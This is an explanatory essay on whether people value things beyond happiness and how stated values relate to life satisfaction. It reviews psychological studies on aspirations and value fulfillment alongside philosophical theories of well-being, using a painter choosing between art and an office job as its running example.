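Philosophers have a more extreme test of whether people want anything besides happiness. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010) summarizes Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, which asked readers to imagine an "experience machine" that would guarantee them complete happiness for the rest of their lives. Once connected, they wouldn't know that their experiences weren't real. Someone who cared only about how life feels should agree to connect, so anyone who refuses must care about something else, such as actually doing things rather than only seeming to do them.

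The experience machine is meant to remove forecasting error by guaranteeing the result. But people may refuse it because they don't believe the guarantee, or because they imagine the horror of being wired up instead of the bliss that follows.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard raised a different objection in 2010, that people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. To test this, De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would want to leave. If people strongly preferred reality, nearly all the students should have chosen to leave. But when they knew only that their real life was different, roughly half chose to stay.

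De Brigard's result makes refusing the machine weaker evidence that people value reality. But it doesn't show that they care only about how life feels, because about half the participants were willing to give up a familiar life with no promise of a happier one. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but others probably wanted their lives to be real.

The 2021 study by Adler and colleagues similarly found that people tended to favor what they already had. Healthier people were more likely to choose the healthy life, and happier people were more likely to choose the happy one. They may have been reluctant to lose what they had, or they may have had it partly because they had always valued it.

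Attachment to the present can't easily explain the job and residency results. People choosing between sleep and money were comparing two new jobs, and the medical students had not yet started at any of the programs they ranked. These studies are therefore better evidence than the experience machine that people want things besides happiness, although they involve much smaller sacrifices. Theories of well-being disagree about whether getting what one wants is good for a person when it makes them less happy, and these studies don't settle that question.

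## Do people who live by their stated values end up more satisfied?

People who put family or purpose ahead of their own happiness may end up no less satisfied if living by their values is itself satisfying. To test this, researchers have to distinguish between endorsing a value, acting on it and realizing it. The accountant with the long commute endorses a value when she says that family comes first. She acts on it when she skips a late meeting to be home for dinner. She realizes it only if she has the close family life she wants, which also depends on her children, her employer and the traffic.

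### Measuring what people value

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used survey of the values people endorse. People rate 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers group the values into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Hanel, Tunç and colleagues report in *Value fulfillment and well-being* (2023) that studies in more than 80 countries have found mostly the same structure.

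A stated value doesn't always clearly belong to one type. When the accountant says "family," she might mean benevolence, which covers caring for people close to her, or security, which includes protecting them from hardship. Benevolence might favor the job near home, while security might favor the one with the higher salary.

The psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan ask about life goals instead. Their Aspiration Index covers seven goals, which they divide into two groups. Intrinsic aspirations are for personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health. Extrinsic aspirations are for wealth, fame and an attractive image. People can rate how important each goal is, how likely they are to attain it and how much of it they have already attained.

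The division between intrinsic and extrinsic goals comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel free in what they do (autonomy), capable (competence) and connected to others (relatedness). According to the theory, pursuing intrinsic goals meets these needs directly, while pursuing extrinsic goals meets them only indirectly and can interfere with meeting them. In *Further examining the American dream*, Kasser and Ryan (1996) found that adults who gave relatively high importance to extrinsic goals had less vitality and more physical symptoms.

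### Wanting something and having it

*The path taken* (Niemiec, Ryan and Deci, 2009) followed 147 graduates of two American colleges. One year after graduating, they rated the importance of each aspiration in the Aspiration Index. A year later, they rated how far they had attained each one and how satisfied they were with their lives. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how strongly each rating correlated with life satisfaction two years after graduation.

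| Aspiration | Average importance | Average attainment | Correlation of importance with satisfaction | Correlation of attainment with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | 6.77 | 5.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Personal growth | 6.46 | 4.83 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Physical health | 6.41 | 4.81 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Community involvement | 5.99 | 4.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Wealth | 3.80 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
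| Attractive image | 3.46 | 3.41 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Fame | 3.00 | 2.19 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

How much the graduates valued close relationships barely predicted how satisfied they would be, because nearly all of them rated relationships close to the maximum. They differed much more in whether they had the relationships they wanted, and those who did were considerably more satisfied. The correlation between valuing relationships and later having them was only 0.29.

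Shani Oppenheim-Weller, Sonia Roccas and Jenny Kurman reported a similar pattern for Schwartz's values in 2018. They measured subjective value fulfillment, meaning how far people feel they can attain what they value. According to Hanel and colleagues, people in nine samples who felt they were fulfilling any of the ten types of value tended to have higher well-being. Fulfillment mattered more than how important people considered the value, which other research has linked only weakly and inconsistently to well-being. Schwartz and Sortheix (2018) also list attaining valued goals as one of three explanations researchers have given for the relation between values and well-being.

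Hanel and colleagues planned their own study to detect a correlation of 0.34, a figure they took from the 2018 work. If we picked two people at random, a correlation of that size and roughly bell-shaped scores would mean that the person who feels more fulfilled in their values also has the higher well-being about 61% of the time.

Fulfillment may also differ across parts of a person's life. In *Value fulfillment and bicultural identity integration*, Oppenheim-Weller and Kurman treat it as something people feel within a particular social identity. The accountant could feel that she is living by her values at work but not as a mother, and a single overall score would not show the difference.

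In the late 1990s, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot studied goals that people set for themselves instead of goals from a supplied list. They examined whether these goals were self-concordant, meaning pursued out of interest or conviction rather than pressure or guilt. According to a summary by Niemiec and colleagues, people were more likely to attain self-concordant goals over a semester. Attaining goals was also associated with greater satisfaction of psychological needs, and the strength of this association depended on how self-concordant the goals were.

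The reason for a goal may matter as well as its content. One accountant might want a better-paid job because she finds the work fascinating, and another because her brother earns more. They could give identical answers about wealth on the Aspiration Index, but only the first accountant's goal is self-concordant.

### Prizing money, looks and fame

In the table, graduates who had attained more wealth were no more satisfied than the others. People who prize wealth presumably expect it to make them happier, and research published in 2010 tested whether they are right. It found that people who valued money, fame and image more than growth, intimacy and community were less happy than others, but still believed that attaining those extrinsic goals was a good route to happiness.

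The researchers then randomly assigned participants to pursue either three extrinsic or three intrinsic goals for four weeks. Participants who prized extrinsic goals again expected more from attaining them. But attaining extrinsic goals did not increase even these participants' well-being, while attaining intrinsic goals tended to make everyone happier. Those who prized extrinsic goals had therefore mispredicted the benefit of attaining something they valued, although four weeks is too short to learn what it is like to be rich or famous. Attainment was also not randomly assigned, so those who succeeded may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

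Niemiec and colleagues reached a similar conclusion over a longer period. When they modeled both kinds of attainment together, attaining extrinsic aspirations had no relation to well-being (a standardized coefficient of 0.00) but went with more anxiety, negative feelings and physical symptoms (0.38). Attaining intrinsic aspirations went with greater well-being (0.77) and fewer of these problems (−0.66). As the table shows, graduates who had attained more fame or a more attractive image were slightly more satisfied, but they also tended to have attained more of their intrinsic aspirations, and in the model those accounted for the higher satisfaction.

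Few of these graduates were close to being rich or famous. On average, they rated their attainment of wealth at 2.30 out of 7, so the study can't show how satisfied they would have been if they had become rich. The Swedish lottery study suggests that having money raises life satisfaction, but placing a high value on money could still be associated with lower well-being.

The study is also weak evidence that intrinsic goals work by meeting psychological needs. The graduates' ratings of how well their lives met their need for autonomy correlated at −0.01 from one year to the next, and the correlations for competence and relatedness were just as close to zero. Their ratings of attainment and well-being were much more stable. In the first year, graduates whose needs were better met were no more satisfied with life, but in the second year they were much more satisfied. Something may have gone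 wrong with the first year's ratings of needs.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined 105 studies of 70,110 people. The table shows the average correlations. "Ill-being" includes depression, anxiety, negative feelings and frustrated psychological needs.

| Aspirations | Well-being | Ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.24 | −0.11 |
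| Extrinsic, simple score | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Extrinsic, relative score | −0.22 | 0.23 |

The simple score is a person's average rating for wealth, fame and image. The relative score subtracts their average for all seven aspirations, or adjusts for it statistically. Bradshaw and colleagues prefer the relative score because the theory predicts harm only when extrinsic goals take priority over others. If I is the average for the four intrinsic aspirations and E is the average for the three extrinsic ones, subtraction gives:

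relative score = E − (4I + 3E) / 7 = 4/7 × (E − I)

A high relative score can therefore come from caring a lot about wealth, fame and image or from caring little about everything else. Someone who averages 5 for extrinsic aspirations and 6 for intrinsic ones has a relative score of −0.57. Someone who averages 3 for extrinsic and 2 for intrinsic has a score of +0.57 and counts as more extrinsic, despite caring less about wealth, fame and image.

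The average correlations allow a rough check on which of these matters more. The simple scores correlate with well-being at 0.07 for extrinsic aspirations and 0.26 for intrinsic ones, and the two kinds of aspiration correlate with each other at 0.24. If we hold intrinsic aspirations constant, the standardized link between extrinsic aspirations and well-being is:

(0.07 − 0.26 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.24²) ≈ 0.01

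The same calculation for ill-being gives 0.10. These figures are approximate because the correlations come from different sets of studies. But they suggest that lower well-being goes mainly with caring little about intrinsic goals, and that extrinsic ambition adds a little distress. If so, the accountant's wish for a higher salary needn't be a bad sign as long as she still cares about her family, her health and her other intrinsic goals. This fits Kasser and Ryan's view that extrinsic goals do harm when they crowd out intrinsic ones.

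The meta-analysis also found a link between attaining extrinsic goals and well-being. Across 12 studies, people who said they had attained more wealth, fame or good looks tended to have higher well-being, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for attaining intrinsic goals. However, the 0.21 correlation does not control for the attainment of intrinsic goals, and in Niemiec and colleagues' model the link disappeared once that was controlled for.

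### Do the averages hold everywhere?

Bradshaw and colleagues call the harm of prioritizing extrinsic goals universal, because they found no reliable differences between regions, ages, sexes or income groups. But only 14 studies, with 2,216 people in total, correlated the relative score with well-being, and 13 of them included North Americans. The average correlation was −0.13 for Eastern Europe, from two studies, and −0.18 for Asia, from one. The true correlation in either region could be zero. With so few studies, the analysis could miss even a large difference between regions.

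Some individual studies point to such a difference. Bradshaw and colleagues cite research in which prioritizing extrinsic goals was associated with lower well-being among Americans but not among Romanians. They also cite a study in which Romanians who prioritized wealth were more satisfied with their lives. Perhaps wanting money does less harm in places where more people need it. The one study of people with low incomes found a correlation of only −0.05, which could be zero, but a single study can't settle the question.

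Another possibility is that people do well when they share the values of those around them, whatever those values are. *I Want to Be a Billionaire*, a study of young people based on the World Values Survey, contrasts this view with self-determination theory and describes earlier evidence on the two as inconclusive.

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to any one person. If intrinsic aspirations correlate with well-being at 0.24, then in a random pair of people, the one with stronger intrinsic aspirations would have higher well-being about 58% of the time. The correlation also compares different people, so it doesn't show that someone would become more satisfied if they started caring more about their community.

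### Which comes first?

People who are already satisfied may find it easier to live by their values. Hanel and colleagues looked for effects in both directions with a diary study of 184 people from India, Türkiye and Europe. On nine evenings, participants reported their well-being and whether they had been able to act in line with five of Schwartz's ten types of value: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity.

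People who fulfilled self-direction values on one day had more positive well-being the next day, and people who fulfilled hedonism values had less negative well-being. There were more effects of well-being on next-day value fulfillment. After a day of more positive well-being, people were better able to fulfill achievement, stimulation and self-direction values. After a day of more negative well-being, they were less able to fulfill achievement values.

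Of the ten possible effects in each direction (five values and two sides of well-being), Hanel and colleagues report two from values to well-being and four from well-being to values. Some could be due to chance, since about one in twenty such tests will look significant when there is no effect. They also describe a 2021 diary study by Grégoire and colleagues in which well-being predicted whether people lived by their values the next day, but living by their values did not predict the next day's well-being.

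Hanel and colleagues expected people to benefit more from fulfilling values they considered important, but found no such difference. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people benefit from living by their own values in particular. Perhaps a day with some freedom is pleasant whether or not a person values freedom. However, 184 people may be too few to reveal a modest difference. The diary also left out benevolence, which includes caring for family and friends, and nine days is too short to show what a value contributes to a life.

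Only 12 of the 105 studies in the meta-analysis followed people over time. *The path from intrinsic aspirations to subjective well-being* (Hope, Holding and colleagues, 2019) was one of them, a large study of whether people who prioritize intrinsic aspirations later have higher well-being. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, they do, and greater satisfaction of psychological needs helps explain why. Measuring aspirations first makes it less likely that the link is simply due to happy people choosing those goals. But something else, such as a supportive family, could encourage both intrinsic goals and later well-being.

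Only one of the 12 studies, by Natasha Lekes and colleagues in 2012, tried to improve well-being by changing how people thought about their aspirations. The researchers taught some participants the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic goals and had them reflect on their own intrinsic goals each week for four weeks. Their well-being rose compared with a control group that did another activity, and some of the gain lasted. This is the best evidence in the meta-analysis that attending to intrinsic goals helps, but participants who had just learned about the benefits of these goals may have reported higher well-being because they expected to feel better.

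Hanel and colleagues also mention experiments in which people felt better and less stressed after affirming their most important values. These experiments tested the effect of thinking about values rather than living by them.

Bradshaw and colleagues think that unmet needs probably drive people toward money and status, and that pursuing those goals probably leaves the needs unmet. They argue that the direction of influence isn't crucial, because improving either people's goals or their well-being should improve the other. But the direction matters to someone deciding what to change. If the accountant wants more money because she is lonely, persuading her to value money less may not make her less lonely.

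Nearly all this research also relies on people to rate their own values and well-being. As with forecasts, cheerful people may rate everything highly, which would produce a correlation even if realizing a value did nothing for satisfaction. The measures overlap too, because the well-being scores in the meta-analysis include how well people's need for closeness to others is met, which is hard to distinguish from attaining close relationships. Friends and relatives could help by rating whether someone is living by their values, much as they rated happiness for Levitt.

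### Is there a gap between values and satisfaction?

The affective forecasting studies don't establish a gap between people's stated values and their satisfaction, because most of them examined predictions about events rather than values. A professor who overestimates how happy tenure will make them has misjudged an event, but may still be right to value scholarship.

The 2010 research comes closest to directly testing whether people expect too much from their values, and it suggests that people who prize money, fame and looks do. By contrast, people who feel they have attained growth, relationships, health and community tend to be more satisfied, though the link is loose enough that many people will realize such a value and still be dissatisfied. But the studies of attainment and fulfillment didn't measure how satisfied people expected to be beforehand, so they can't show whether those expectations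 were wrong.

The graduates' ratings suggest a more ordinary gap between what people value and what they have. They rated the importance of close relationships at 6.77 out of 7 and their attainment at 5.47. For community involvement, the figures were 5.99 and 4.05. Importance and attainment are different things, so the difference between the ratings is only a rough measure of how far people fall short. Still, someone with such a gap may be dissatisfied because they haven't realized their values, even if they chose the right ones.

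To test the stronger claim, researchers could ask people which value matters most to them and how satisfied they would be if they lived by it, then return years later to compare the forecasts with their actual satisfaction. The accountant, for example, would predict how satisfied she would be if she ate with her children every night, then do so for long enough to find out.

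## When values and satisfaction disagree, which shows what is good for a person?

Suppose a painter says that making art matters more to her than anything else. She paints full time, sells little and rates her satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10. She expects that taking an office job would lower her rating to 3, but after a year in the job she would rate it at 7.

Telling her about this forecasting error might not change her mind. She could believe that she would one day rate her satisfaction a 7 and still think the office would be worse for her. Whether she could be right depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the term for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than just useful for getting something else.

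### Theories of well-being

Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, describes a similar artist, who is miserable because of poverty and rejection but judges that becoming an accountant would make life worse. Hedonists would disagree with the artist if accountancy brought more happiness. They hold that well-being is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, however important the person thinks pleasure is.

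For a hedonist, the painter's future satisfaction rating of 7 is only indirect evidence. It suggests she would feel better in the office, but income is more closely related to life satisfaction than to momentary feelings. A regular salary could raise her rating without making her days more pleasant, so a hedonist would rather have a record of her moods in both jobs.

The experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes another, comparing eighty years of a rich human life with the life of an oyster that feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If pleasure averages +10 in the human life and +0.01 in the oyster's, the oyster's total is greater once it has lived more than 80,000 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better, but many people would never choose it.

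The philosopher Wayne Sumner holds instead that a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied with it, provided the satisfaction is authentic. It has to be informed, so someone who is content only because she doesn't know her partner is unfaithful is not doing well. It also has to be autonomous, meaning nobody has manipulated her into it. If the painter's satisfaction in the office met both conditions, it would itself be what made her life go well, rather than evidence of some further good.

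That seems to favor the office, but the painter's opinion of office life would change after a year there. On Sumner's theory the later opinion presumably counts, since by then she would be living that life. Her opinion could keep changing, though. Plant describes an older person who was very satisfied with a youth of hard partying and now believes that those years went badly. If such revised judgments are authoritative, how good the office is for the painter may depend on what she thinks of it at 70.

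Plant rejects the view that people's own judgments decide how well their lives go. If they did, the painter could stay in her studio, decide that her life was going as well as possible, and thereby make it so. She could do this freely and with full information, so her judgment would meet Sumner's conditions. Even if people can't sincerely change such a judgment at will, a sincere change of mind, with nothing else different, seems too little to turn a bad life into an excellent one. Plant also objects that dogs can't evaluate their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that setting a dog on fire doesn't reduce its well-being.

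Plant also discusses two doubts raised by the philosopher Daniel Haybron. The first is that people have no settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, so any single rating is partly arbitrary. The second is that being satisfied with a life means finding it good enough, which is different from thinking it good. The painter might say 7 in the office because she has no complaints. Plant answers that people with authority over their own lives may add things up however they like, and that the theory could ask how well life is going instead of whether it is satisfactory. This protects the theory, but surveys ask about satisfaction, so Haybron's doubts still apply to the painter's 7.

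According to Peter Railton's theory, something is good for the painter if a fully informed version of herself would want her to want it, given her actual situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why information matters with the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like.

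The informed painter would know about the 7, how the office meetings would feel, and whether her paintings would improve. She might then want the office, or decide that the 7 doesn't matter much to her. So her satisfaction is evidence of what is good for her only to the extent that she would care about it once she knew everything else. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, objects that the informed self is supposed to want what is good for the actual painter, and so must already have some idea of what that is.

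Even perfect information might leave a person with strange desires. In an example from the philosopher John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that a life spent counting grass would be best for her.

Objective list theorists can say that neither values nor satisfaction settles what is good for a person. They hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If artistic achievement is on the list, it matters whether a painter's pictures are any good, and neither her devotion to painting nor her satisfaction can show that. Her satisfaction is at most a sign that she has some of the things on the list, such as pleasure.

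The usual objection is that this could make something good for a person even if it doesn't appeal to her at all, which Railton called "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good." Some theorists therefore say that the items on the list benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. If the painter does good work without enjoying it, her achievement doesn't benefit her on a theory that requires enjoyment, but it does on a theory that requires only that she want it.

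### Kahneman's change of mind

Daniel Kahneman at first defended experienced utility. In the cold-water experiment, people's memories led them to choose extra pain, which made their later judgments look like a distorted record of what they had felt. The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011) quotes him as having once believed that "only experienced happiness matters" and that people's ratings of their lives are an imperfect guide to it. By 2011 he had concluded that this view was "not tenable."

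Kahneman found that happy people tend to spend much of their time with loved ones, whereas satisfied people tend to have reached conventional goals, such as a good income and a lasting marriage. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* points out that people who are busy with long-term goals don't necessarily make time for friends, although seeing friends makes them feel good. Kahneman concluded from such choices that people don't try to maximize happiness. Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman* (2019) quotes him as saying that they want to "maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives."

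This argument is about what people want, so it shows what is good for them only if getting what they want is what matters. A hedonist can reply that people pursue conventional success partly because they mispredict how it will feel. The argument also doesn't fit the painter, who wants to make paintings rather than to think highly of her life. Kahneman came to regard the conflict between happiness and satisfaction as unsolved, rather than simply replacing happiness with satisfaction.

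Kahneman also thought that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons. The painter's salary and job title might compare well with her old classmates', and that alone could raise her rating. If she thinks such comparisons are a bad way to judge a life, she has some reason to give her rating of 7 less weight.

### Contentment with poor options

The painter might also become satisfied with the office because she had no better choice. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit poor options. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, because the fox doesn't notice or choose the change.

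If the painter left her studio because she couldn't pay the rent, and then decided she had never cared much for art, we might suspect sour grapes. But if several firms had turned her down before she took up painting, her contempt for office work could also be an adaptive preference, and her later satisfaction in an office job could be the more trustworthy attitude.

Elster suggested that a preference someone has learned from experience should survive a change in her options, whereas one that merely fits her options should change back. To tell which kind the painter has, someone could offer her a free studio after her year in the office. If her old longing returned at once, her contentment had probably depended on having no alternative.

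The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting poverty or oppression may learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what they think they can get. They may then report being content while they are hungry or ill. A government that relied on their reports could do more for discontented people who have plenty than for them. Sen thought we should look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well and move about freely. Plant similarly worries that if people's own judgments decide how well they are doing, persuading poor people to rate their lives highly could do them as much good as making them richer, and would be easier.

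This reasoning is easy to take too far. Many people with disabilities rate their lives about as highly as other people do, and some critics dismiss these ratings as a result of adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this dismissal assumes what it is meant to prove, that disability is bad for people. Adapting to something doesn't show that it is bad for you. Gay people in a hostile society may say that they wouldn't want to be straight, and few of us would now dismiss that as adaptation. Unless we have independent reason to think that a disability makes a person's life worse, Barnes thinks we should believe what disabled people say about how their lives are going.

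Barnes's argument doesn't refute Sen's, because hunger and untreated illness provide the independent reason that Barnes asks for. But it shows that a person's contentment in circumstances others would hate isn't enough to identify an adaptive preference. Anyone who calls a preference adaptive also has to say what the person is missing and why it matters, which requires some view of well-being that goes beyond satisfaction.

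How the painter became satisfied also matters. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation covers many processes, including coping strategies and support from other people, and can help or harm people. Her 7 would be fairly reassuring if she made friends at the office and grew proud of her work there, but less so if she had to avoid galleries and old friends to keep from being upset.

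### What a rating can hide

The painter's rating might rise even if her life felt no better. While she was painting, a 10 may have meant a career of major exhibitions. In the office it may mean a promotion and a nice house, which are easier to get.

A hedonist would say that a change like this only makes her ratings misleading. On Sumner's theory, it matters what has changed. If she has lowered her standards, she is more satisfied than before, and so better off as long as her satisfaction is authentic. If she has only started using the number 7 for what she used to call a 5, nothing has improved. Researchers could ask her to rate the same descriptions of other people's lives before and after the move. Higher ratings the second time would show that her use of the scale had changed, but not whether she had changed her standards or only her numbers.

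Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. According to *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, some critics think English people seem happier than Poles only because English speakers use "happy" more freely than Poles use the Polish equivalent.

Haybron worries, more basically, that people often don't know how they feel even now. Someone can be tense for months without noticing, the way people stop hearing a refrigerator's hum. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) describes his earlier theory that happiness consists partly in dispositions, such as a tendency toward a relaxed or cheerful mood. The painter might honestly report feeling fine in the office, yet snap at anyone who interrupts her. On this theory, she would be less happy than she thinks.

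More frequent prompts wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a person who doesn't notice her tension will leave it out of every answer. But to show that she is mistaken, researchers need other evidence, such as how well she sleeps or what her friends have noticed. In the coin-toss study, friends and relatives mostly agreed with what participants said about their happiness. And if the painter overlooked the same amount of tension in both jobs, she could still tell which one felt better.

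Her stated values are open to the same kind of error. *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge* discusses an account on which people need evidence and effort to know important facts about themselves, and others may sometimes know better. A person who can be wrong about whether she is anxious can also be wrong about whether she cares most about art. So Haybron's worry gives her a reason to doubt her ratings, but no reason to trust her stated values more.

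### Choices that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences defeat the usual way of making decisions. A person is supposed to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

Paul argues that people can't do this for an experience such as having a first child. They don't know what it will be like for them, so they can't assign it a value. The experience may also change what they care about, so that the values they start with no longer apply. Paul suggests that they can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

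Working in an office is a mild example, since most people have some idea of what it involves. But suppose the painter really can't imagine it. Critics of Paul reply that she can ask people who have done it. If 70% of former artists like her rate their lives at 8 and the other 30% at 4, her expected rating is:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

That is higher than her present 5, and she can work it out without knowing what it is like to be in the office. Paul worries that someone who decides this way is setting aside her own point of view in one of the most personal choices of her life. The average also may not fit her. Still, if other people's reports predict satisfaction well, she would need a good reason to ignore them.

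But the painter can't learn from those reports which values to use, because the former artists are judging office life by the values they have now. The table shows how she might rate each life by the values she would have in it and by the values she would have in the other.

| | By the values she has as a painter | By the values she would have in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 5 | 2 |
| Office job | 3 | 7 |

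Whichever life she leads, she will think it better than the other. Shogenji proposes judging each life by the values she would have while living it. She would then compare the 5 with the 7 and choose the office. Shogenji's own example is a choice between becoming a musician and living in idle pleasure. An idle person may dislike the thought of practicing, but she can foresee that she would come to value it as a musician, while idleness would eventually bore her.

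One advantage of the rule is that it doesn't simply favor whatever a person values today, but it could also justify replacing values that already serve her well. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a man with a happy, fulfilling life who could take a pill that would replace his attachments with more satisfying ones. By Shogenji's rule, he should take it. Many people in his position would refuse because they care about the people they already love, not just about being satisfied. If that is a good reason, the painter may also have a good reason to turn down the 7.

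Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, points out that events can also change people regardless of how those events feel. Chang's example is Steve Jobs, who may have been transformed by being fired from Apple itself rather than by how it felt. So even if the painter knew exactly what office life was like, she might not foresee how giving up her place in the art world would change her.

### Value fulfillment

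Valerie Tiberius looks for a middle path between theories that take people's attitudes as they are and theories that set those attitudes aside. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius argues for the value fulfillment theory, which holds that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she realizes the things she values. The values have to suit her emotionally, and she has to be able to realize them together and see them as making her life go well.

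On this account, valuing something takes more than saying it matters. A person who values being a parent makes plans to spend time with her child and enjoys that time. She is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and she considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going. What people say they value is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of their values. The painter may sincerely say that art comes first even though most of her plans and feelings are about something else.

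People can also fail by their own values without knowing it. If the painter values making good pictures, she doesn't fulfill that value just by believing her pictures are good. So satisfaction can't be the goal on this theory, since a person may be satisfied only because she overestimates how well she is doing.

Satisfaction still matters, partly because almost everyone values enjoyment. Lasting dissatisfaction can also be a sign that a person's values don't suit her, or that she is pursuing them in the wrong way. Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but has no talent for it and will only be frustrated. Jane might do better to give up novels and pursue the same values by taking up an art she is good at, or by finding something creative in other work that suits her talents.

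The same reasoning could lead the painter to an office job if she could be creative there, as she might be when designing exhibitions. She might give the same rating of 7 to a job processing insurance claims because it is easy and pays well, but that job might fulfill much less of what she cares about now.

The theory also doesn't imply that she should sacrifice everything else to the value she ranks highest. Tiberius describes Bob, who values both work and family, which often compete for his time. He would probably be less fulfilled overall if he gave up either one. Working all the time would bring diminishing returns and harm his health and relationships. Similarly, the painter might lose little as an artist if she spent three days a week in an office, and gain a good deal as a friend or parent.

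Tiberius doesn't expect anyone to calculate an exact total. People usually have several lives open to them that would be about equally fulfilling, and their options change as they get older. A 25-year-old painter might do equally well as an artist or an accountant, but after twenty years of painting she would have much more to lose by changing careers.

Even if the painter's values are bad for her, a friend shouldn't necessarily try to change them. Tiberius thinks it can make sense to override someone's values when they are truly harmful, the person could change, the helper knows enough about her situation, and the two have the right kind of relationship. Whether the relationship is right depends on trust, closeness, tact and how much their lives are connected. These conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. A friend might reasonably suggest that the painter try another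 kind of work, but would need a much better reason to stop lending her money for canvas.

### A value that doesn't suit her, or one that is hard to live by?

The theory is useful to the painter only if she can tell whether her dissatisfaction is a reason to change her values, and she can't tell that from a rating of 5. Suppose three other painters also give a rating of 5 and say that art comes first. Ruth loves painting but lies awake worrying about rent. Tom has painted badly by his own standards for fifteen years. Ines paints well and sells her work, but she feels nothing when a picture comes out right, and she took up painting because her father was a painter.

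Ruth's value seems to suit her, so she should try to change her circumstances. Tom is in much the same position as Jane and could look for another way to be creative. Ines has the best reason to question the value itself. Fabian (2022), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, combines Tiberius's theory with psychological research to explain how people identify and refine the values that suit them. Some of that research is about what people base their self-worth on. Ines, for example, might realize that she paints to feel worthy of her father.

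To tell such cases apart, we need to know what each painter is dissatisfied with. Phone prompts could show whether they feel bad while painting or only when they open their bills. Another test would be to pay their rent for six months, which should make Ruth feel much better but probably not Tom or Ines. It would also help to know whether they still enjoy other things they value. If Ines no longer enjoyed her friends or her food either, she might be depressed, and her lack of feeling would be weak evidence of whether painting suits her.

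The theory has more trouble with someone like Marta, who finds painting an ordeal. She paints well, has thought about it for years, and still judges it the most worthwhile thing she could do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of Tiberius's 2018 book, points out that the theory is ambiguous about such conflicts. Marta's feelings might show that she doesn't value painting as much as she thinks, in which case she should reconsider. Or she might value it as much as she thinks, but have feelings that make it hard to pursue. In that case, an iron-willed ascetic who never let her feelings get in the way could be living very well.

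Tiberius's later work suggests that the conflict is bad for Marta either way. According to Tiberius's *Books & Papers*, a 2022 article written with the psychologist Colin DeYoung defines well-being as the effective pursuit of values that don't conflict and that suit a person's emotions, motives and beliefs. Tiberius and the philosopher Jason Raibley go further in a newer chapter. They think that valuing something wholeheartedly, with one's motives, judgments and feelings in line, is directly good for a person, according to the University of Kansas's *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026).

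If they are right, Marta loses something by living according to her value, even if she is right to hold it. Whether she loses too much depends on her alternatives. If she could find work that she enjoyed and thought nearly as worthwhile, she would have a good reason to change, but if the only alternative were a pleasant job that she thought pointless, she might do better to keep painting. So we can often use the theory to identify what is wrong, but in a case like Marta's we can't use it to decide how much enjoyment should count against conviction.

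The theory also has trouble when a person's values have adapted to poor options. The University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor* reports Tiberius's view that people's standards of success can change over time. Ruth might stop hoping for a museum show and be content to finish one good picture a month. That could be wise, or she could be dismissing the show only because she thinks she can't get one. Under the theory, we can criticize the change only by appealing to something else Ruth values, such as honesty with herself or her old wish for an audience.

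This usually leaves a person with plenty of other values to appeal to, because people's values rarely all change at once. But someone who grew up under oppression might have no other values on which to base an objection. The reviewer notes that, under certain conditions, even a contented slave's life could go well according to the theory. The pill raises the same difficulty, since the man's new attachments would give him no reason to regret losing his old ones. Tiberius says that people need some stability in their values, but that it is hard to say how much. An objective list theorist can condemn slavery more easily, but has to explain why the items on the list are good for someone who doesn't care about them.

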